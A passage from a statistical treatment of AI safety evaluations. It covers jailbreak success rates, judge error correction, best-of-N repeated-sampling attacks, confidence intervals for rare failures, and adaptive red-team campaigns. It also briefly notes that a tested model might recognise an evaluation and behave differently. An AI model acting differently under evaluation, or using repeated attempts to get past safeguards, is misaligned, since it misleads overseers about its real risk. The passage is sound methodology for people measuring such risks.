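Wei and Nobel ran a simplified version on four data sets with 30 or 100 training examples. Coverage was 96% to 100%, compared with 80% to 91% for the ordinary bootstrap, and the intervals were about twice as wide. They point out that the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the ordinary bootstrap is also valid in large samples when no responses lie exactly on the boundary. The new method may do better in small samples because its intervals are wider. Their modification, which considers only classifiers trained on subsets of the data, had coverage of 93% to 99% with narrower intervals.

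Splitting the data avoids the problem because the number of errors a fixed classifier makes on new examples is a binomial count. But the result depends on the split. In *Discussion on "Adaptive confidence intervals for the test error in classification"*, Bühlmann (2011) suggests making 100 to 500 random splits, computing a p-value from each, and doubling the median. This controls the type I error rate without a large-sample approximation. However, it assesses classifiers trained on half the data, and the doubling makes it conservative.

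### Reporting a smooth quantity instead

A developer can avoid these difficulties by adopting a new estimand, such as the share of bootstrap resamples that pass. This replaces the verdict's step with an S-shaped function of the measured rate. Bühlmann calculates that, for a model exactly at its limit, the verdict has a variance of 1/4 over repeated tests and the share has a variance of 1/12. Bühlmann also calculates that the share has a lower mean squared error than the verdict, as an estimate of the probability that a fresh test would pass, whenever the true rate is within about 2.3 standard errors of the limit.

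This threefold reduction in variance doesn't help someone who has to decide. If the developer releases the model when the share is above 50%, the rule is almost the same as comparing the measured rate with 5%, and just as unstable.

Using mean severity changes the metric more substantially. The evaluator averages the judge's 0-to-1 scores without setting a threshold for success. The standard error of this mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n.

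Averaging the scores can greatly improve precision when they vary continuously. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and a new version of the model shifts all of them up slightly. If 5% of scores exceed the cut-off, an evaluator who only counts those scores needs about 4.5 times as many prompts to detect the shift as one who compares means. When one of the other 95% of responses gets worse, the count changes only if its score crosses the cut-off.

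Jailbreak scores often have a very different distribution, because a refusal scores exactly zero. Suppose 95% of responses are refusals and the other 5% have scores with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With 400 prompts, the relative standard error is 22.6% for the mean severity across all responses and 21.8% for the success rate, so the continuous score is slightly less precise in relative terms. Most of its uncertainty comes from how many attacks succeed, and variation in the severity of the successes adds a little more.

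### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers also debated sharp and smooth metrics when studying how language models improve with scale. Some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, seemed to appear suddenly once models were large enough. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted published results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth improvement, though they allowed that some jumps might be real.

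A metric can create such a pattern through simple arithmetic. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% to 98% raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 35% to 82%. A modest improvement in each step could therefore move a model from well below a limit on dangerous tasks to well above it.

Later work found abrupt changes even with continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on two multiple-choice tests at different points in training, measuring accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three began to improve markedly once the training loss (the model's average error in predicting text) fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions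 in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation inside the model.

These replies weaken the general claim that sharp metrics cause apparent jumps in ability, but they don't show that any particular jump is real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks abrupt only under a binary metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mathematical form of a metric matters less than how it relates to mastery of the task.

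The dispute is about how true performance changes as models improve, not about sampling error, so it doesn't settle how to estimate a verdict. It does suggest a reason to report continuous scores alongside a limit: developers can use rising accuracy on individual steps as an early sign that a model is approaching a dangerous capability, while its success rate on the whole task is still close to zero.

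### When a policy sets a limit on a rate

A continuous score can't replace the rate if a law or company policy limits the rate. A mean severity of 0.03, for example, would neither meet nor break xAI's former 1-in-20 rule.

Success rate and mean severity can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a response counts as a success if it scores above 0.5, and a model fails if its success rate exceeds 5%. One model gives a fully harmful answer, with a score of 1, to 6% of requests and refuses the rest. It fails, with a mean severity of 0.06. Another gives vague answers with a score of 0.125 to 60% of requests and refuses the rest. It passes with a success rate of zero, but its mean severity is higher, at 0.075. Which model is safer depends on whether many vague answers do more harm than a few complete ones, and someone has to make that judgment before choosing the metric.

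Mean severity can sometimes put an upper limit on the success rate. On the StrongREJECT scale described earlier, the lowest score above 0.5 is 0.625, so the success rate can't exceed the mean severity divided by 0.625. If the true mean severity is at most 0.031, the true success rate is therefore at most 5%. But the same inequality holds in every sample, so the limit calculated from a sample's mean severity is never lower than the success rate counted in that sample.

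Stating the policy's limit as a mean severity would at least make it match what is measured. It would also bring back the hard threshold, because a model whose true mean severity was exactly at the new limit would pass about half of its tests.

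## Thresholds on single responses and single prompts

A developer who keeps the success rate as its metric still has to decide which responses count as successes. If a judge gives each response a score S, the attack success rate is

P(S ≥ c)

for some cut-off c. With c fixed in advance, the measured rate is an ordinary proportion with a reliable standard error, as explained earlier. But that standard error covers only the chance variation in prompts and responses. It makes no allowance for a judge that starts scoring the same responses differently.

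### Drift in the judge's scores

A judge's scores can drift when its provider updates the underlying model or when the evaluator rewords its instructions. If every score rises by a small amount δ, responses that used to score between c − δ and c become successes, and the rate rises by about

f(c) · δ,

where f(c) is the density of scores at the cut-off (the share of responses per unit of score).

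Suppose 10% of scores lie within 0.02 of the cut-off, spread evenly. This band is 0.04 wide, so the density is 0.10/0.04 = 2.5, and a drift of 0.02 moves the rate by 5 percentage points. A model measured at 7% would move to 12% or 2%, depending on the drift's direction. With 400 prompts, this shift is nearly four standard errors, and testing more prompts doesn't make the shift smaller. A much smaller change would matter in the running example, where the model passed with 18 successes against a maximum of 20. It would fail if three responses just below the cut-off moved above it. An evaluator can check for drift by keeping a set of old responses and rescoring them whenever the judge changes.

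Many scores take only discrete values, so they have no density at the cut-off. The StrongREJECT scale described earlier moves in steps of 0.125. If 6% of responses score exactly 0.5, changing the rule from "above 0.5" to "at least 0.5" adds 6 percentage points to the success rate. A slight drift in the judge may change nothing, but if the judge becomes one rating point harsher on some of those responses, they all cross the cut-off at once.

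When responses are sorted into only a few labels, the choice of which labels count as failures can decide whether a model passes. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, had a judge sort responses to harmful prompts into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, complied fully about 1% of the time and partially another 6.5%. It would meet a 5% limit if only full compliance counted as failure, but not if partial answers also counted, since the rate would then be about 7.5%.

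Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gives failure rates for two models under three definitions, using the same 9,000 responses per model each time:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful responses and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| The above and incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

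The scoring rule also matters for AI agents. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, rescored one set of recorded runs under two rules and got success rates of 21.7% and 1.2%.

A better cut-off helps only if the judge tends to give harmful responses higher scores than harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open-weight models. For one judge and one model, the probability that a random harmful response outscored a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance. No choice of c can make such a judge accurate. Another automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 responses as harmful, which removed most obvious refusals, so the near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases and is weak evidence of accuracy over a whole test.

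### Cut-offs estimated from data

Evaluators often choose c by comparing the judge's scores with a set of human labels. The cut-off is then an estimate, ĉ, with its own sampling error. If c₀ is the value that unlimited calibration data would give, the error in the measured rate is approximately

[p̂(c₀) − p(c₀)] − f(c₀)(ĉ − c₀).

The first term is the usual sampling error, and the second is the drift formula with the error in ĉ as the drift. If the calibration data are separate from the test data, the variances of the two terms add. With a density of 2.5 and a standard error of 0.01 for ĉ, the second term has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which raises the total for the model at 7% from 1.3 to 2.8 points.

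A bootstrap that resamples only the test responses leaves out the second term. The evaluator should also resample the calibration data and recompute ĉ each time. This works well if ĉ is a smooth statistic such as a quantile. Suppose the evaluator sets ĉ so that 5% of a reference model's 400 responses score above it, then tests a new model with similar scores on 400 prompts. The calibration and test samples contribute equal error, so the standard error at 5% is 1.54 percentage points, compared with 1.09 from the test sample alone.

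Choosing the cut-off ĉ that agrees with the most human labels causes more problems. Agreement jumps as c moves past each labelled response, so the error in ĉ typically shrinks only like m^(−1/3), where m is the number of labels. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels. The standard bootstrap also fails for ĉ. If the scores cluster and two cut-offs agree with the labels almost equally well, a few labels can determine which one is chosen, shifting the success rate by the share of responses that score between them.

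### Majority votes

A threshold can also apply to pᵢ, the probability that prompt i succeeds on a single run. An evaluator who runs each prompt several times might report the average of the pᵢ, the share of prompts that succeed on most runs, or the share that succeed at least once.

Suppose one prompt in ten succeeds 45% of the time and the others never do. The average success rate is 4.5%. No prompt has pᵢ above one half, so the share of prompts that usually succeed is zero. The share that succeed at least once in ten runs is about 10%. With a 5% limit on each measure, this model would pass the first two and fail the third.

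A majority vote estimates the share of prompts with pᵢ above one half, but it can be badly biased when many prompts are close to that value. In this example, the true share is zero, but with five runs per prompt the evaluator would report 4.1% on average, because a prompt with a 45% success rate succeeds in most of its five runs 41% of the time. The average is still 3.1% with 25 runs and 1.6% with 101. As in the earlier example with ten runs per prompt, adding prompts doesn't reduce the bias.

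With an odd number of runs, the errors cancel if the pᵢ are distributed symmetrically around one half. Such symmetry is unlikely for a model that refuses most requests, since more prompts will usually have pᵢ just below one half than just above it. A majority vote will then tend to overstate the share of prompts that usually succeed. It will also hide prompts that succeed only occasionally, which matter if an attacker can try repeatedly.

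### Any success in N attempts

By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in N = 100 attempts, compared with 10% for a prompt that succeeds 0.1% of the time. The formula acts as a soft threshold on pᵢ because the chance of at least one success rises gradually with pᵢ, reaching 50% at about 0.7/N, or 0.7% for 100 attempts.

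This makes any-of-N rates hard to predict from a few runs. A prompt with a 1% success rate has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, and substituting the observed rate of zero into the formula then gives an any-of-100 rate of zero, when the true rate is 63%. An unbiased estimate requires at least N runs because, as in the earlier argument, the target is a polynomial of degree N in p.

The average success rate isn't enough to predict the any-of-N rate either. If every prompt succeeds 1% of the time, the any-of-100 rate is 63%, but if one prompt in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, it is 1%. In Larsen's data, about 6% of responses complied fully. If every prompt had that success rate, 72% would have succeeded at least once in 20 runs. Only 13% did (454 of 3,504 model-prompt pairs), because most prompts never succeeded and a minority succeeded often.

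Chouldechova and colleagues list several estimands besides single-attempt and any-of-N rates. For example, an attacker can choose the best method for each request or use one method throughout, and published papers have called both "Top-1". They argue that comparing two rates supports a conclusion about safety only if the estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measure of its estimand.

One study showed how much the choice between per-response and per-prompt metrics matters. It tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts, collecting 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 sampling settings. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

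Histograms of the per-prompt success rates explain the difference. At higher temperatures, many prompts succeeded less often, but others went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, so the average hardly changed. For example, if 20 prompts in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%. If 15 always succeed, 50 succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is 65%.

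Chouldechova and colleagues found that 83% of 160 unmodified prompts succeeded at least once in 50 responses from the smaller Llama 2 model. An earlier study had reported success rates of 31% for single responses to these prompts and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, which got about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent advantage could come from its extra attempts.

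Judge errors accumulate over attempts too. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time, then after 50 attempts per prompt it will have reported at least one success for 64% of prompts, even if the model never complies. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that used up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false positives. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success.

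Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict any-of-N rates from smaller tests by assuming that the pᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with shape parameters a and b. For large N, the rate is then approximately

1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A smaller a means that more prompts have success rates close to zero, so the any-of-N rate approaches 100% more slowly. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, which they use in a simulation, the rate is 9% for one attempt, 74% for 100 and 89% for 1,000.

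Using 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by 15 attempts. Their model assumes that every prompt has a positive chance of success, so if some prompts never succeed, its predictions will be too high at large numbers of attempts.

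### Studies of repeated sampling

Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A prompt "flipped" if its runs didn't all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance). Averaged over the models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Across all 20 runs, the flip rate was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

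Some flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. The models' outputs varied slightly even at that setting, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware, but some prompts got five identical responses. The judge gave mixed labels to these identical responses for 9 of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B. Judge error therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 flips at temperature 0.

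A flip rate also depends on the number of runs. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared labels from smaller samples of runs with the majority label over all 20 runs. A single run agreed for 92.5% of prompts, three runs for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. These figures are somewhat too high because the 20 runs include the smaller sample. Larsen concludes that single-run evaluations are unreliable, which is true for labels on individual prompts. This doesn't mean that using a single run per prompt biases the overall rate. As shown earlier, even the usual standard error is correct if the prompts are a random sample.

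A similar qualification applies to Broadwater's study, which tested four models on about 90 prompts at temperature 0, first with three runs per prompt and then with 100. For every model, fewer prompts had no failures after 100 runs than after three. This would happen even if the three-run failure rates were accurate, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing all three runs but only a 37% chance of passing all 100. The longer test is better at identifying prompts that sometimes fail.

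### Correcting for judge errors

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct the measured rate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of genuine successes that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of other responses that it flags. If the true success rate is p, the judge reports on average

r = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for errors in screening tests:

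p̂ = (r̂ − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Suppose the judge in the running example has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The observed 4.5% then becomes (4.5 − 2)/0.88, or 2.8%.

The correction also increases the standard error. The division by 0.88 raises it slightly, but the larger problem is that the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

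[r(1 − r)/n + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀]/(TPR − FPR)²,

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled successes and non-successes. When p is small, the TPR term nearly vanishes, but the FPR term keeps almost its full weight. This table applies the formula to the example:

| Human labels | Standard error, 400 judged prompts | Standard error, unlimited judged prompts |
|---|---|---|
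| Error rates known exactly | 1.18 points | 0 |
| 100 successes, 100 non-successes | 1.95 points | 1.55 points |
| 19 successes, 181 non-successes | 1.66 points | 1.17 points |

The third row follows Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels. With the second row's labels, the simple 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from 0 to 6.7%. The correction moves the estimate further below the 5% limit but raises the upper end of the interval slightly, from 6.5% to 6.7%. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version of this interval that works better in small samples.

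Having people label 200 randomly chosen test responses, without a judge, would give a standard error of 1.17 points at the same true rate. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using instead. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of response, the condition implies that it must be right about 96% of the time at a true rate of 5%, even with unlimited judged prompts. At a true rate of 50%, about 85% is enough. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although one judge did on an easier benchmark.

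In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit to the judge's scale instead of adjusting the measured rate. In the example, a true rate of 5% corresponds to a judged rate of 6.4%. They then subtract from the converted limit a margin of 1.645 standard errors, which includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If those error rates are known, the model passes with at most 17 flagged responses in 400. If they are estimated from 100 labels of each kind, the maximum is typically 13. The model had 18 flagged responses, so it would fail in both cases.

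The extra uncertainty makes it much harder for a safe model to pass. With a perfect judge and a limit of 12 successes, a model with a true rate of 2% passes about 94% of the time. With this judge, it passes about 74% of the time if the error rates are known and about 42% if the evaluator estimates them from 100 labels of each kind. Feng, Shen and colleagues say their method is guaranteed to control wrong passes in finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. That term could matter here because 100 non-successes would contain only about two false positives.

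Both methods also assume that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration data and the test. Suppose the evaluator measured an FPR of 2% on one model, but the FPR is 4% on the model being tested. A true rate of 4% would then appear as 6.2% after correction, and the model would seem to exceed its limit. Such differences do occur. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that one judge's accuracy on responses to unmodified requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another. Error rates can differ even when accuracy is the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two models with true success rates of 50%, yet its labels give rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

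Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the bias that arises when evaluators reuse one calibration set to compare two models. This bias is proportional to 1/J, where J is the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Reusing a calibration set led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

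An alternative, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judged rate. It doesn't divide by J, so it is more stable with a poor judge. It also usually had more power in the tests by Feng, Shen and colleagues. But it needs human labels on responses from the model being tested. Lee and colleagues also show that it becomes biased if the success rate differs between the labelled responses and the test.

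Whichever method the evaluator uses, they shouldn't choose the judge or its cut-off with the same labels they use to measure the judge's errors. If they do, the selection bias described earlier will tend to make the estimated error rates too low for the judge that looks best on those labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues recommend using a separate set of labels to make the choice, or correcting for the number of judges tried.

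## Small samples and zero observed failures

Many safety limits are close to zero. For example, MLCommons' top grade requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. A model exactly at that limit would average 0.4 failures per 400 prompts, and about two-thirds of such tests would find none. The usual error bars are unreliable with so few failures, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### A rate near the edge of its range

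A count of failures can't go below zero, so when few failures are expected, its distribution is lopsided and a bell curve describes it badly. This problem comes from the data, not from kinks or jumps in a formula applied to the failure rate, because here the evaluator wants only the rate itself.

The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the expected number of failures, np, not just the number of prompts. In the running example, 400 prompts at a 5% rate give 20 expected failures, and the approximation is tolerable. But if the true rate is λ/n, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−λ) however large the sample is. Inference is therefore difficult when the true rate is of order 1/n, whereas near a kink it is difficult when the distance from the kink is of order 1/√n. Hirano and Porter's theorem doesn't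 cover rates of order 1/n, because it assumes that the true rate is a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

When a model fails none of n test prompts, the estimated standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) is zero, so the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap gives the same interval because it can only resample passes. But a model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a 100-prompt test.

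### Four intervals for the same result

The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, computes the standard error at the observed rate. Three alternatives avoid this:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, with the standard error computed at p. After zero failures, its upper end is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²).
- The Clopper–Pearson interval drops a rate only if it gives a probability below 2.5% to a count as low as the observed one, or to a count as high. After zero failures, its upper end solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025.
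- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the possible rates. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, then after x failures the rate has a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

| Interval | 0 failures in 100 | 1 failure in 100 | 18 failures in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | 2.5% to 6.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 2.9% to 7.0% |
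| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 2.7% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.24% to 5.4% | 2.9% to 7.0% |

The alternatives nearly agree about the upper end, which is the one a developer needs to show that a rate is low. They differ more in coverage. These are exact figures for nominal 95% intervals with 100 prompts:

| True rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
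|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 92.1% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 96.6% |

When the true failure rate is 0.1% or 1%, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss it only when a few chance failures push their lower end above it, which makes the model look worse than it is. The textbook interval mostly misses when there are no failures, because it then rules out every positive rate and makes the model look better than it is.

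### Simulations of small tests

Bowyer and colleagues compared the four intervals and the bootstrap in simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies and generated 200 data sets for each accuracy and test size. The textbook interval's 92.5% coverage, mentioned earlier, was for the 100-question tests. The bootstrap's coverage was also too low, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to their nominal coverage at every size. Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary, so they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

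The simulated models' accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few had failure rates below 5%. The textbook interval's average coverage of 92.5% therefore mostly reflects higher failure rates. For failure rates near zero, its coverage with the same 100 prompts can be 63% or less. The even spread also matched the Bayesian method's prior. With accuracies drawn from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but less so as the tests grew.

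Clopper–Pearson seems a better choice than Wilson for a pass-fail limit. Its coverage guarantee holds at every true failure rate, not just on average over many models. After zero failures in 100 prompts, the upper end of its interval is also slightly below Wilson's.

Bowyer and colleagues then simulated questions in clusters, with a different success probability for each cluster. Intervals based on the clustered standard error that Miller recommends did not have correct coverage on small tests, and this standard error is zero when there are no failures. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had correct coverage at all test sizes, though it had the advantage of matching the process that generated the data.

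When two models answered separate questions, the textbook interval for the difference in their accuracy was also much too narrow on small tests. The odds-ratio intervals from Fisher's exact test always had enough coverage but were often useless. With three questions per model, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide. The Bayesian method, which draws many pairs of accuracies from the two models' distributions and subtracts one from the other, had close to nominal coverage. If two models each have no failures in 100 prompts, this method gives an interval of about −2.9 to 2.9 percentage points for the difference, whereas the textbook interval contains only zero.

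When both models answered the same questions, the non-Bayesian methods again did poorly on small tests. But when the models' true accuracies were equal, the textbook interval for paired data did about as well as the Bayesian one.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a developer wants to reject a failure rate of 1% at the 5% level and will accept no failures at all. A model with a rate of exactly 1% passes n independent trials with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the developer needs

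0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

which means 299 trials.

If the plan allows one failure, the condition becomes

0.99ⁿ + n · 0.01 · 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the smallest n is 473. The extra 174 trials make the test more forgiving of good models: one with a true rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time, compared with 74% under the zero-failure plan. The developer has to choose between the plans beforehand. Starting with 299 trials and extending to 473 after a single failure would raise the risk of passing a 1% model to 7.6%.

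Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, a zero-failure plan needs about 3/p trials to reject a failure rate of p. The exact number is 59 trials for 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Equivalently, n trials without a failure give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For small n, this approximation is slightly higher than the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the exact bound to an AI evaluation method that raised no false alarms on 20 components. The upper limit on the false alarm rate is 13.9%, within the 20% tolerance set in advance. Dividing the same results more finely gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper treats this figure as descriptive only, which is sensible because results from the same component may not be independent.

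### How far a clean result moves the odds

Rejecting a 1% rate doesn't show how much more plausible a lower rate has become. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two candidate rates, a higher one p₁ and a lower one p₀. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, zero failures on all 520 gives Λ = 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens when p₀ is half of p₁.

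| Higher rate | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The required number of prompts is approximately −ln Λ/(p₁ − p₀), so halving both rates doubles it. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. With that ceiling, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. This boundary depends on the ceiling and on how much evidence is required, but much less on the lower rate. If the lower rate were exactly zero, the boundary would drop only to about 1 in 144,000.

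The amount of evidence required depends on the harm each kind of error would do. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur's rule requires Λ to be at most 0.01. Meeting that threshold takes 915 prompts without a failure when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Kaur also points out that zero failures can be stronger evidence than one failure. In a test of 520 prompts comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, zero failures carry 1.4 times as much information as one. Both results favour the lower rate, since we would expect about five failures at the higher rate. One failure is nearly seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

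Kaur then checked the sizes of eight public evaluation suites against these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to reject a 1% failure rate if no failures are observed, but none has the 2,995 needed to reject a 0.1% rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Comparing two models is harder still. If one fails 1% of the time and the other half as often, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59% across the suites, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

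The audit calculates with sample sizes and assumed failure rates, so it doesn't rank the suites by quality. The suites also differ in what they measure. The largest, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and the smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts to measure unnecessary refusals.

### Clustered prompts and adaptive attackers

All of these sample sizes assume independent trials. Kaur notes that benchmark authors often write prompts in families, and suggests dividing n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as a rough correction, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

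That correction is designed for variances and can be inaccurate for the chance of seeing no failures. For example, a test might use 300 prompts in 30 families of ten, with a true failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1. If the prompts were independent, the chance of no failures would be 4.9%. Correcting with the design effect gives 20%, while a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, gives 12%. Under that model, the developer needs 43 families, or 430 prompts, to bring the chance below 5%. If all ten prompts in a family always had the same outcome, the chance with 30 families would be 74%, and the developer would need 299 families to bring it below 5%.

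Repeated runs of one prompt aren't independent trials either. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt–model pairs had no failures in three runs. Three of the four models failed in roughly 7% to 11% of runs, and the other failed in 31.9%. If failures had been independent at those rates, only 61% to 68% of pairs would have had no failures.

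Adaptive testing violates the independence assumption more severely. A human attacker who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, hasn't run 100 independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a repeat must start from scratch with a different attacker or random seed. The same formula then applies, but p₁ becomes the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and p₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

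One good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If it would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. If the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of fixed prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much. But if the campaign would succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model and still 90% against an unsafe one, even five unsuccessful campaigns would cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

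These success rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. An evaluator can estimate the 90% by attacking a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, but the estimate will be too high if the tested model recognises the evaluation and behaves differently. Finding a model known to be acceptable is even harder. So adaptive testing may get past the sample-size limit, but it requires two uncertain inputs that a fixed test doesn't need.

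### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Another way past the limit is to make failures more common in the test and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling:

1. Alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often.
2. Sample k responses x₁, …, x_k from the altered model.
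3. Weight each harmful response by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

A harmful response that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every response that the original can. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate harm rates of about 1 in 10,000 for a single prompt. They generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

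Low failure rates matter when a model answers the same request many times. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

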